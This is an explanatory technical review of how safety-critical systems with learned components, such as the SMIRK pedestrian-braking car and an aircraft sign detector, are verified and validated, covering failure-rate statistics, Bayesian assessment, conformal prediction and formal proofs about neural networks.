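# Verification and validation of AI-enabled safety-critical systems: theory, experimental design and testbeds

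## What it means to verify and validate a system with a learned component

Engineers use verification and validation to establish that a technical system is fit for use. Verification checks that a system, or a part of it, meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the system suits its intended use, which includes checking that the requirements were the right ones. Both matter most for safety-critical systems, such as flight controls, railway signals, ventilators and car brakes, whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Engineers have decades of practice at checking such systems when people wrote every rule in the software, and much of that practice depends on people being able to read the rules. Many newer systems, however, contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data by machine learning.

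One example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A camera films the road, a neural network detects any people, and software applies the brakes if a collision is close. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents such a system, SMIRK, from the first requirement to the last test. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. But the documents are public, so readers can trace how a written requirement about pedestrians becomes numerical requirements for the neural network.

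A hazard is an event or state of the system that can lead to harm. The SMIRK team identified two hazards: the car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more serious, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the team judged that the driver could not counteract it. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines safety as risk below the level that society tolerates in a given setting. That level differs, for example, between a commercial flight and a military one in the same aircraft. Someone therefore has to decide what risk is tolerable before any test can show that a system is safe.

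A requirement states what the system must do to keep the risk down. SMIRK's main requirement is that the car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missing a pedestrian and braking for one who isn't there.

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates the world, where people have needs and write requirements, from the machine, which has specifications. A specification states precisely what a component or system must do, and under which conditions. Most verification concerns only the machine, while validation must also relate it to the world. Shaw regards the step from requirement to specification as particularly hard because it requires understanding both. For SMIRK, this step involves expressing "a pedestrian" in terms of a grid of 752 by 480 pixels.

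### The V-model

The usual picture of this work is the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V by analysing hazards, writing requirements for the whole system, and refining them into requirements for subsystems and then components. They build the components at the bottom, then work up the right arm, checking each component against its specification, the assembled parts against the design, and the whole system against the original requirements and its intended use. This structure helps them catch errors early, since a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the system exists.

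The left arm of the V contains SMIRK's requirements. A radar measures how soon the car would reach whatever is ahead. When that time falls below four seconds, the network must identify any pedestrian in the camera image, and a separate check must reject images that do not resemble the training data. Within 80 metres, the network must reach 93 percent accuracy, with at most one false alarm per thousand images. This distance fits the four-second threshold, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in that time. Within 50 metres, the network may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians. At the bottom of the V, the team trained a standard object-detection network on simulator images. On the right arm, they tested the network alone on images not used in training, and then inside the simulated car.

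Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that the left arm of the V assumes a complete specification at every level, because engineers check each refinement against the level above. They counted the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and found that about half still apply without a complete specification. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the implementation, about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, and the testing methods are barely affected. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. These weighted counts show where the standard's methods stop applying, but they don't measure how much safety is lost as a result.

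### Which steps the learned component upsets

The difficulty starts near the top of the V-model's left arm, with defining the word "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and finds that an unambiguous definition remains an open problem. The dictionary definition excludes a person in a wheelchair. SMIRK's requirements cover only people in an upright pose, so they exclude someone who has fallen on the road. No known rule about pixels separates people from everything else, which is why engineers train a network on examples. The white paper concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness and completeness. The National Academies committee goes further and says that the set of training examples is the specification for a learned component.

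Salay and Czarnecki had already rejected using a training set in place of a written specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including those nobody has tried, whereas a training set covers only the inputs in it and may not represent the others. Good performance on the training data also doesn't verify the network, because training fits the network to those data.

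SMIRK illustrates this point. Its simulator had eight human figures, and the team ran 616 scenarios with each, varying speed, direction, distance and position on the road. They trained the network on only three of the figures, all adults, so the specification of a pedestrian, taken literally, was those three figures. The boy and the road worker appeared only in the final verification images, which tested whether the network could generalize beyond its training examples.

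The disagreement is partly about wording, because the committee also regards a specification by data as always incomplete. An assumption of smoothness fills the gap, namely that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs. This seems reasonable for two photographs of the same man one step apart, but it can fail badly. In one of the National Academies examples, a change too small to see made a well-known network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

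If data serve as a specification, engineers have to check them as strictly as they check code, and many do not. Shaw gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, some of them in hospitals and airlines, by distributing a flawed configuration file in July 2024. The company had validated its last code release in February and had since changed only data. The SMIRK team, by contrast, wrote requirements for the images themselves, which had to be relevant to the driving task, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. For example, the box drawn around a pedestrian could exceed the smallest box that fits by at most 10 percent.

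The same lack of a definition limits formal checking, because a proof needs a mathematical property and nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this image" as one. Some perception requirements can be stated precisely. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, use hazard analysis to derive how far away the system must detect a pedestrian in each situation, how quickly and with how much uncertainty, given the lighting, clothing and obstructions. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) argues for a formal language for stating such requirements. Its motivating example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, where sensors detected the pedestrian but the software kept changing her classification and so could not predict her path. A formal rule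 can catch a label that keeps changing, but it cannot establish that a stable label is correct.

The bottom of the V changes too. A programmer's bug is in a particular place, where someone can find and remove it. Training adjusts millions of parameters to reduce a measure of error, which rarely reaches zero even on the training data. The trained network therefore has an error rate, but that rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed over time. The SMIRK team therefore added a requirement that in 99 percent of runs of five successive images, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If misses occurred independently at 7 percent per image, about 4 percent of runs would contain two or more, so a network that just met the single-image requirement would fail this one. In practice misses tend to cluster, since a coat that blends into a hedge in one frame will probably still do so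 a tenth of a second later.

Learned components also complicate the last step, maintenance. In conventional software, a programmer can fix one function without changing the others. Retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once, so a network that gets better at detecting children in raincoats may get worse at something else, and test results from the old network can't be assumed to hold for the new one. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) warned that when something in a learned component is slightly off, the result can be "complete degradation of the entire system". That is one person's experience, but it explains why a car maker can't treat a retrained detector as a minor update.

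### Conditions of use, and data that no longer match them

Safety engineers make the problem manageable by restricting a system to an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions (places, weather, traffic, users) in which it is meant to work. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the team needed 34 separate documents and other items of evidence to argue that the learned component was safe.

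A stated domain helps only if the car can detect when it has left that domain. Satellite positioning shows whether the car is on a motorway. Fog is harder to detect because it may require a camera and another learned component, which also makes errors. The National Academies committee proposes training such a detector on examples from outside the domain that cover every way the car could leave it.

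Even inside the domain, the data used for training or testing may differ from the data the system encounters in use. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift, and the committee lists three causes. The first is a gap in coverage, as when the training images show stop signs in good weather and the car encounters one in a storm. The second is simulation. Engineers simulate dangerous scenes because they can hardly collect them on the road, but simulated images differ from real ones, and Borg and colleagues report that this most weakens their examples of objects that are not pedestrians. The third is a change in how common each kind of case is, which can happen without any new kind of input. Learning algorithms lower the average error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. For this reason, a system trained on scans from a university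 hospital can do worse in a hospital for military veterans, and a pedestrian detector could do worse outside a primary school.

A network can also give the right answer by relying on the wrong evidence, which researchers call a shortcut. The committee describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Ordinary tests can miss a shortcut like this because test images usually come from the same source as training images, so the snow is in both and the score stays high. Similarly, a pedestrian detector trained mainly on people at zebra crossings might depend on the stripes, and testing it on more people at zebra crossings would not reveal this. To find a shortcut, engineers have to break the correlation deliberately, for instance by changing the background behind the same person.

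The committee calls an environment open if things nobody anticipated will turn up in it, as they will on public roads. A car may meet an unfamiliar vehicle or animal without leaving its operational design domain. The usual remedy is a novelty detector, which compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of familiar objects. But a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, its representation may look familiar, and the detector will not flag it.

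Testing a novelty detector is difficult for a related reason, because examples of the unknown are no longer unknown once an engineer has collected them. For SMIRK, these examples were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Engineers can hold some of these shapes back and estimate the detector's error rate on them, but the estimate holds only if the novelties in the test resemble those on the road. The committee found that the validity of novelty detection, and of detecting departures from the operational domain, rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. More test images of the same kinds do not help. Some of the evidence can come only from use, although engineers want it beforehand.

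### The National Academies report and a more radical view

That finding comes from a 2025 National Academies report, the broadest recent attempt to set the field in order. The report covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, health care robots and the power grid, but not chatbots or the wider debate about AI safety. The committee describes it as a snapshot of knowledge and practice at the end of 2024, though some of its figures are older. For example, it contrasts the one-in-a-billion error rates that safety engineers expect with the best image classifier's 97 percent accuracy, a figure from a 2019 paper. Newer models may well have changed that figure, but the argument about specifications and novelty does not depend on it.

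The committee's central claim is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and have little to do with each other. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes two members on the difference. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine learning has concentrated on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. The claim rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, and joint projects like SMIRK are exceptions. Still, the difference explains a good deal, because a researcher who reports one average over a large test set has no reason to check which pedestrians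 account for the errors.

The committee would keep the V-model but revise each part. Engineers would start from a catalogue of driving scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would cause more harm. They would use the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, to estimate how much data each target requires. Components would output uncertainty estimates so that the car can slow down when the network's uncertainty is high. A separate team would collect its own data for verification. After release, work would continue in an "outer loop" of detecting novelties, gathering examples, retraining and validating again.

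Some systems theorists argue that such repairs are not enough, because existing ways of planning verification assume that a system's behaviour stays the same throughout its life. An engineer can rely on an earlier test result only if that assumption holds. A system that keeps learning in service is designed to change its behaviour, so its earlier test results stop being valid as it operates. These theorists therefore consider learning systems a new family that needs a new theory of verification.

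The strength of the objection depends on when the system learns. SMIRK's network stops learning before release, so its behaviour changes only when someone installs a new version, and the outer loop allows a new check each time. The objection applies fully to a system that adjusts itself between checks. The committee allows for some adjustment of this kind, suggesting that components might recalibrate their uncertainty during use as conditions change.

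Developers of automated cars already work in repeating cycles. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, judge that the V-model is reaching its limits and redraw it as a cycle fed by simulated and real data. They compare this cycle with practice at Waymo and Tesla. Waymo predicts safety before release and then checks the prediction against performance on the road. Tesla runs new networks silently in customers' cars, where more than 200 triggers pick out likely errors and send data back for retraining. Ullrich and colleagues add that Tesla had not disclosed how it argues that a silently tested network is safe enough to drive. Such a cycle corrects errors quickly, but someone still has to decide how much of the evidence for one version applies to the next.

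### The kinds of evidence

No single method settles the matter for the pedestrian brake. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the main limits. Testing and simulation give no formal guarantee. Formal verification does, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as the presence of a person. Statistical verification can offer only probabilities, and a check that runs during the drive has no access to the right answer. Engineers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own question:

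- Statistical testing: how often does the brake fail, and how much driving would it take to support that figure?
- Mathematical proof about the network: does the answer stay the same for every image within a stated distance of this one?
- Mathematical proof about the closed loop, in which detector, car and road act on one another over time: if the detector's error stays within a stated bound, does the car always stop in time?
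- Runtime monitoring: can a simpler check notice during the drive that something is wrong, and hand control to a fallback?
- Falsification, an automated search for a scenario in which the system breaks its specification: in what circumstances does the car hit someone?
- Designed experiments and trials: is it the dusk, the dark coat or the missing zebra crossing that causes the misses?
- Shared testbeds, where several groups test under known and repeatable conditions: does another team get the same result?
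- Crash records and investigations: what happened on real roads that nobody had thought to test?
- The safety case, a structured argument that draws on all the others: is the brake acceptably safe for this car, on these roads?

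## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The most direct evidence about the pedestrian brake is a record of how often it fails. Suppose engineers drive the car at a dummy pedestrian n times and it stops every time. The brake's failure probability may still be above zero, since a brake that fails once in a million approaches will almost certainly pass a thousand of them. The n successes can only rule out failure probabilities above some bound, which falls as n grows.

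### The 3/n bound

Let p be the unknown probability that the brake fails in any one trial. If p is constant and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3 percent, and making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

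The 95 percent confidence level means that if p were above 3/n, a test of this length would show no failures at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that p is below 3/n is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the target engineers quote most often for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting that claim takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand. The target is less extravagant than it sounds because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical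 systems.

The road target is looser. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this kind of calculation to road deaths in 2016, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) restates their result. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car needs to drive 275 million miles without one to support the claim that it is as safe. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of doing that, and a car ten times as safe would still have a fatal event within that distance about a quarter of the time. Showing a 20 percent improvement on human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, over which such a car would have around 43 fatal events.

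All of this assumes that the test conditions are chosen so that the trials resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. The count also applies only to the software version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, so a car maker that retrains its network every month would, strictly, have to restart the count each time.

### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

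*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

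Reliability growth models offered a possible way to avoid the wait. They fit a curve to the decline in failures as programmers find and fix bugs, then extrapolate to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

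Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Programmers remove those early and are left with faults that rarely cause failures, each of which takes longer to find and improves the program less when removed. In the testing of one command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not. This problem is even greater for a neural network, because the usual "fix" is retraining.

 

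Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that acts rarely, and that engineers can test much faster than real time, may be testable even at these rates. Suppose a car needs emergency braking for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. One missed pedestrian per billion hours then means one miss per million emergencies, and 3 million emergencies without a miss would support that figure. Nobody could stage that many on a track, but a simulator might run them, in which case the claim holds only as far as the simulator resembles the road. The exception doesn't cover ghost braking, which can happen at any moment of the drive, so engineers have to count it by the hour.

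Both papers claim that testing alone cannot demonstrate such low failure rates, not that the rates are unattainable. The claim rests on arithmetic, so faster computers and better networks have not refuted it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that civil aviation guidelines deal with the problem by setting failure probabilities for hardware but deliberately setting none for software. For software, they instead require a development process whose rigor depends on how severe a failure would be. Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical target for learned components.

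### From wrong images to failed stops

The National Academies committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap between 97.0 percent image accuracy and an error rate of one in a billion. That may be true, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The accuracy is per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The committee gives no unit for the one-in-a-billion rate, which engineers normally state per hour of system operation. The 97.0 percent may also be a top-5 score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

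At ten images a second, a detector with a 3 percent error rate gets about 1,080 images wrong an hour. This makes the gap look worse, but one missed image rarely matters because a car approaching a pedestrian films the same person many times. Suppose the brake fails only if the detector misses the person in ten successive images. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁶, which is far lower than anyone requires.

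Now suppose that 1 percent of the misses persist through all ten images, like those caused by the coat that blends into a hedge. The probability of missing the person in every image is then at least 0.03 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000. That is about 500 billion times higher than if the misses were independent, even though the detector's accuracy on single images is the same. Halving the miss rate would cut the probability by a factor of about 1,000 if the misses were independent, but only by half if 1 percent of them persist. The share of misses that persist therefore matters far more than the accuracy that researchers usually report.

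Correlation between test results also reduces the effective n in the 3/n bound. If 10,000 images come from 100 approaches, with 100 images each, and results within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula for clustered samples divides 10,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 200 independent images. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the correlation as a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, which an assessor has to reason about alongside the failure rate.

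The same caution applies to backup components. If a radar and a camera each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, they will both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written versions of a program. Showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take an infeasible amount of testing.

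Pai's paper derives the image accuracy an aircraft system needs from the target set for the whole system. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and help warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. Pai starts from the safety assessment, which rates a missing or false alert as minor because the pilots are still looking out of the window. Pai then divides the permitted failure probability among the parts of the system, allows for two signs per flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 in 10,000 for failing to confirm a sign.

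The network sees each sign in 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial distribution to calculate that the largest miss rate that meets the limit is 12.4 percent per image. Pai then sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. At that rate, the software would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000. A network that misses a sign in 10 percent of images can therefore be good enough, which no one would expect from the committee's comparison.

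The formula's predictions are optimistic, though. For a detector with a miss rate of 2 percent, it predicts less than one unconfirmed sign in a billion, yet engineers would hesitate to trust many detectors that perform at least as well. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are correlated, and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for checking whether the network meets it. Yet a detector could meet the 10 percent requirement while 1 percent of its misses persisted through all 12 images. It would then overlook at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit. Engineers would therefore have to test the limit on whole signs directly, with about 15,000 independent approaches and no missed sign. Pai also leaves out false alarms and objects that resemble signs, and says that the requirements are too optimistic as a result.

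### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew before the test, which the 3/n bound leaves out. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate seemed beforehand (the prior), then updates those probabilities using the test results. However, few assessors can justify a complete prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape, and a shape chosen for mathematical convenience can make a system look safer than the evidence warrants.

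Conservative Bayesian inference requires less than a full prior distribution. In the version of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor supplies three numbers: the developers' target failure rate, the confidence that they reached it, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real car, since tyres can burst, for instance. Many priors fit these numbers, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test and reports that confidence.

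In the paper's example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90 percent confident before road testing that they succeeded. The tests need only show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. For a record without deaths, the worst prior consistent with the assessor's belief puts 90 percent on a car that just meets the target and 10 percent on one that falls just short of the claim. The starting odds are therefore 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test driving has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises them slightly. The number of miles required is ln(19/9) divided by the difference between the two death rates, or 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), which is 69 million.

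That saves three quarters of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. An assessor with only 10 percent confidence in the target would need 476 million miles, more than the classical calculation requires. The saving comes entirely from the earlier evidence, and in this example the assessor must already believe something much stronger than the claim under test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety channel that stops the car when the network errs. The channel would contain no machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from automated cars. The method also never supports a claim of a failure rate lower than the original target, however far the car drives.

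Failures during testing greatly increase the mileage this method requires. To support a claim of a 20 percent improvement on human drivers when 43 deaths occur during testing, the conservative calculation requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical one.

The kind of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm, the same two errors as in the pedestrian brake. If the log records only that "one failure" occurred, an assessor can regain the lost confidence after enough further failure-free operation. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, the assessor may never regain it. The initial beliefs set a minimum for the two errors combined but not for each one separately, so they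 allow for a worst case in which a good monitor never raises false alarms, and a single false alarm therefore proves that the monitor is not a good one.

Assessors who can justify a lower bound for each type of error, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁵, avoid this problem and need only a finite amount of further testing. An assessor who uses a coarse log as cautiously as possible can still end up with more confidence than the full record would justify.

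### Conformal prediction

The methods so far estimate how often a component errs. Conformal prediction instead replaces the component's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The National Academies committee illustrates this with photographs of a fox squirrel. With the probability set at 99 percent, the set contains more labels when the photograph is harder to classify.

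For example, a network might assign probabilities to the labels "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "neither", and engineers might want sets of labels that contain the true one at least 80 percent of the time.

1. They take nine labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad prediction.
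2. They sort the scores. Suppose these are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.65 and 0.90.
3. They multiply 80 percent by the number of images plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth score, 0.65, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, they keep every label whose score is at most 0.65, meaning that its probability is at least 0.35.

If the network assigns a new image 93 percent for "pedestrian", the set contains only that label. If it assigns 48 percent to "pedestrian", 40 percent to "cyclist" and 12 percent to "neither", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a cautiously designed car would brake for either.

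The guarantee holds for any network, even a poor one, as long as the ten images, nine old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80 percent chance of being among the lowest eight. A poor network produces larger sets, and a set that always contains all three labels gives the car no information about the image.

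Exchangeability is hard to satisfy on the road. Calibration images from summer and a new image from a snowstorm violate it, and so do successive images from one drive, where a hard image tends to follow another hard one. The guarantee also holds only on average across all images. If one image in ten shows a scene at dusk and the rest show daylight, sets that are always right in daylight but right only 90 percent of the time at dusk still reach 99 percent overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for conditions such as dusk, but only if they have thought of the condition and have enough images of it.

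The stated coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. With only nine images, the true coverage of a particular calibrated detector varies around 80 percent with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. More images reduce this variation, but as with the 3/n bound, the minimum number of images grows in inverse proportion to the allowed error rate. Step 3 requires at least 99 calibration images for 99 percent coverage and almost a billion for an error rate of one in a billion.

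### Learning theory and changing conditions

Learning theory studies how well a network's performance on a sample predicts its performance on new data. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is a limit the gap is unlikely to exceed. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) connects this theory to safety engineering. If inputs are weighted by how often they occur in use, a classifier's expected error rate equals its probability of failure on demand, a standard measure in functional safety.

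They divide this error into three parts. The first arises because training did not find the best version of the chosen network, the second because even the best network of that design would not be ideal, and the third because the data are ambiguous, as when two people label the same image differently. More training reduces only the first. A larger network may reduce the second, while reducing the third requires better data, perhaps from another sensor.

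Under the simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, measuring an error rate to within a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent test images. Pai applies it to the runway signs with a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points, half the distance between the required and the maximum miss rate, and a δ of one in 1,000. The test then needs 26,393 images, which is feasible. But the number grows as 1/ε², so for very rare failures this bound requires far more tests than the 3/n bound.

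It also holds only for a network that was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. Training picks one network out of a vast number because it fits the training images, so a bound based on those images has to allow for every network that training could have picked. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the simplest such bound would require about 77 billion training images to meet Pai's tolerance. Sharper bounds exist, but a fresh test set is more practical for most safety claims.

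Both kinds of bound assume that conditions in use match those in the sample. If they don't, engineers can still bound the failure probability, provided they can limit the difference. For example, if no situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure probability can be at most ten times as high, and the 3/n bound becomes 30/n. No such limit exists for a situation that never arose in testing.

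Recent work deals with this partly by narrowing the claim. Salako and Muhammad count only the monitor's decisions within one "operational slice", such as dry urban daytime driving at 10 to 15 metres per second with software version 5.2. This figure is easier to defend, but each additional slice needs its own evidence, and a hundred slices could need a hundred times the testing.

The National Academies committee would rather train the network for a range of conditions, so that the risk stays tolerable for every mixture of scenarios within that range. It warns that this network may be too cautious to perform well, and proposes combining this approach with adjustment during use. For example, a car that predicts where a cyclist will go can check the prediction a few seconds later and correct its uncertainty estimate. Such checks help less with a pedestrian whom the camera never detected, since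 there may be no prediction to check.

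## Mathematical proof about a trained neural network

A test checks one input at a time, so even 3 million simulated approaches leave most possible camera images untried. A proof can cover every input in a set at once, because a trained network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. The network verification problem is to show that every input in a given set produces an output in an allowed set. For the pedestrian brake, the input set could be every image that differs from one labelled photograph by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in each colour channel of each pixel. The allowed outputs would be those in which "pedestrian" gets the highest score.

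A counterexample is an input in the set whose output is not allowed. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof, a counterexample or both. It is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property is true. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to return "unknown".

### Why the problem is hard

Most networks in this research use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU to the sum. If we knew whether each neuron's sum was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming could check the property quickly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰.

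No known method avoids this growth in every case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it. Researchers show that finding one can be hard by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the logic puzzle of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

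*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT puzzles as neural networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "A or not B or C", one neuron can compute ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C), which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Two more neurons per variable can compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is 0 only if A is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities 0 solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This result concerns the worst case, though, and many useful networks are much easier to verify.

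### A proof by hand

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). The property to prove is that z never exceeds 0.6. A graph shows this, since z is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. Nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs, so verifiers calculate bounds instead.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so z is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the first neuron's value at x = 1 with the second neuron's value of 0, which occurs only when x is 0.5 or less.

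A linear relaxation avoids some of this by keeping track of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2 and on or above the lines 0 and x. These three lines form a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. The second neuron is likewise at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. So z is at most (x + 1)/2 minus the larger of 0 and x − 0.5. This bound is greatest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. That is closer to 0.6 but still above it.

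The last step splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is negative or zero, both neurons output 0, so z = 0. If x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so z is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases z is below 0.6, which completes the proof. The true maximum of z is 0.5.

Interval arithmetic could reach the same result, but only by cutting the range of x into at least five pieces. To prove that z never exceeds 0.51, it would need 50 pieces. Good bounds matter as much as fast computers, because with five inputs, a grid of 50 pieces per input would have over 300 million cells.

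### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers automate these steps with a method called branch and bound. A verifier first propagates bounds through the network, layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, it picks an unstable neuron, meaning one whose sum could still be positive or negative, and splits the problem into those two cases. It calculates new bounds for each case, closes the cases where the property holds, and splits the others again. The verifier also searches for counterexamples, usually by projected gradient descent, which starts from an input in the set and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the property. The verifier stops when it has closed every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

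The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, takes its name from two sets of numbers that tighten the bounds. To save time, it replaces the two lower lines of each triangle with a single line, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example worked by hand, a slope of 0 for the second neuron gives z ≤ 1, a slope of 1 gives z ≤ 1.5, and a slope of one half gives z ≤ 0.75, which is as good as the full triangle. The tool finds good slopes for all the neurons together by gradient ascent on a graphics processor (GPU). The β numbers account for the constraints that the splits impose, such as a particular neuron's sum being positive, when the tool calculates the bound for each case.

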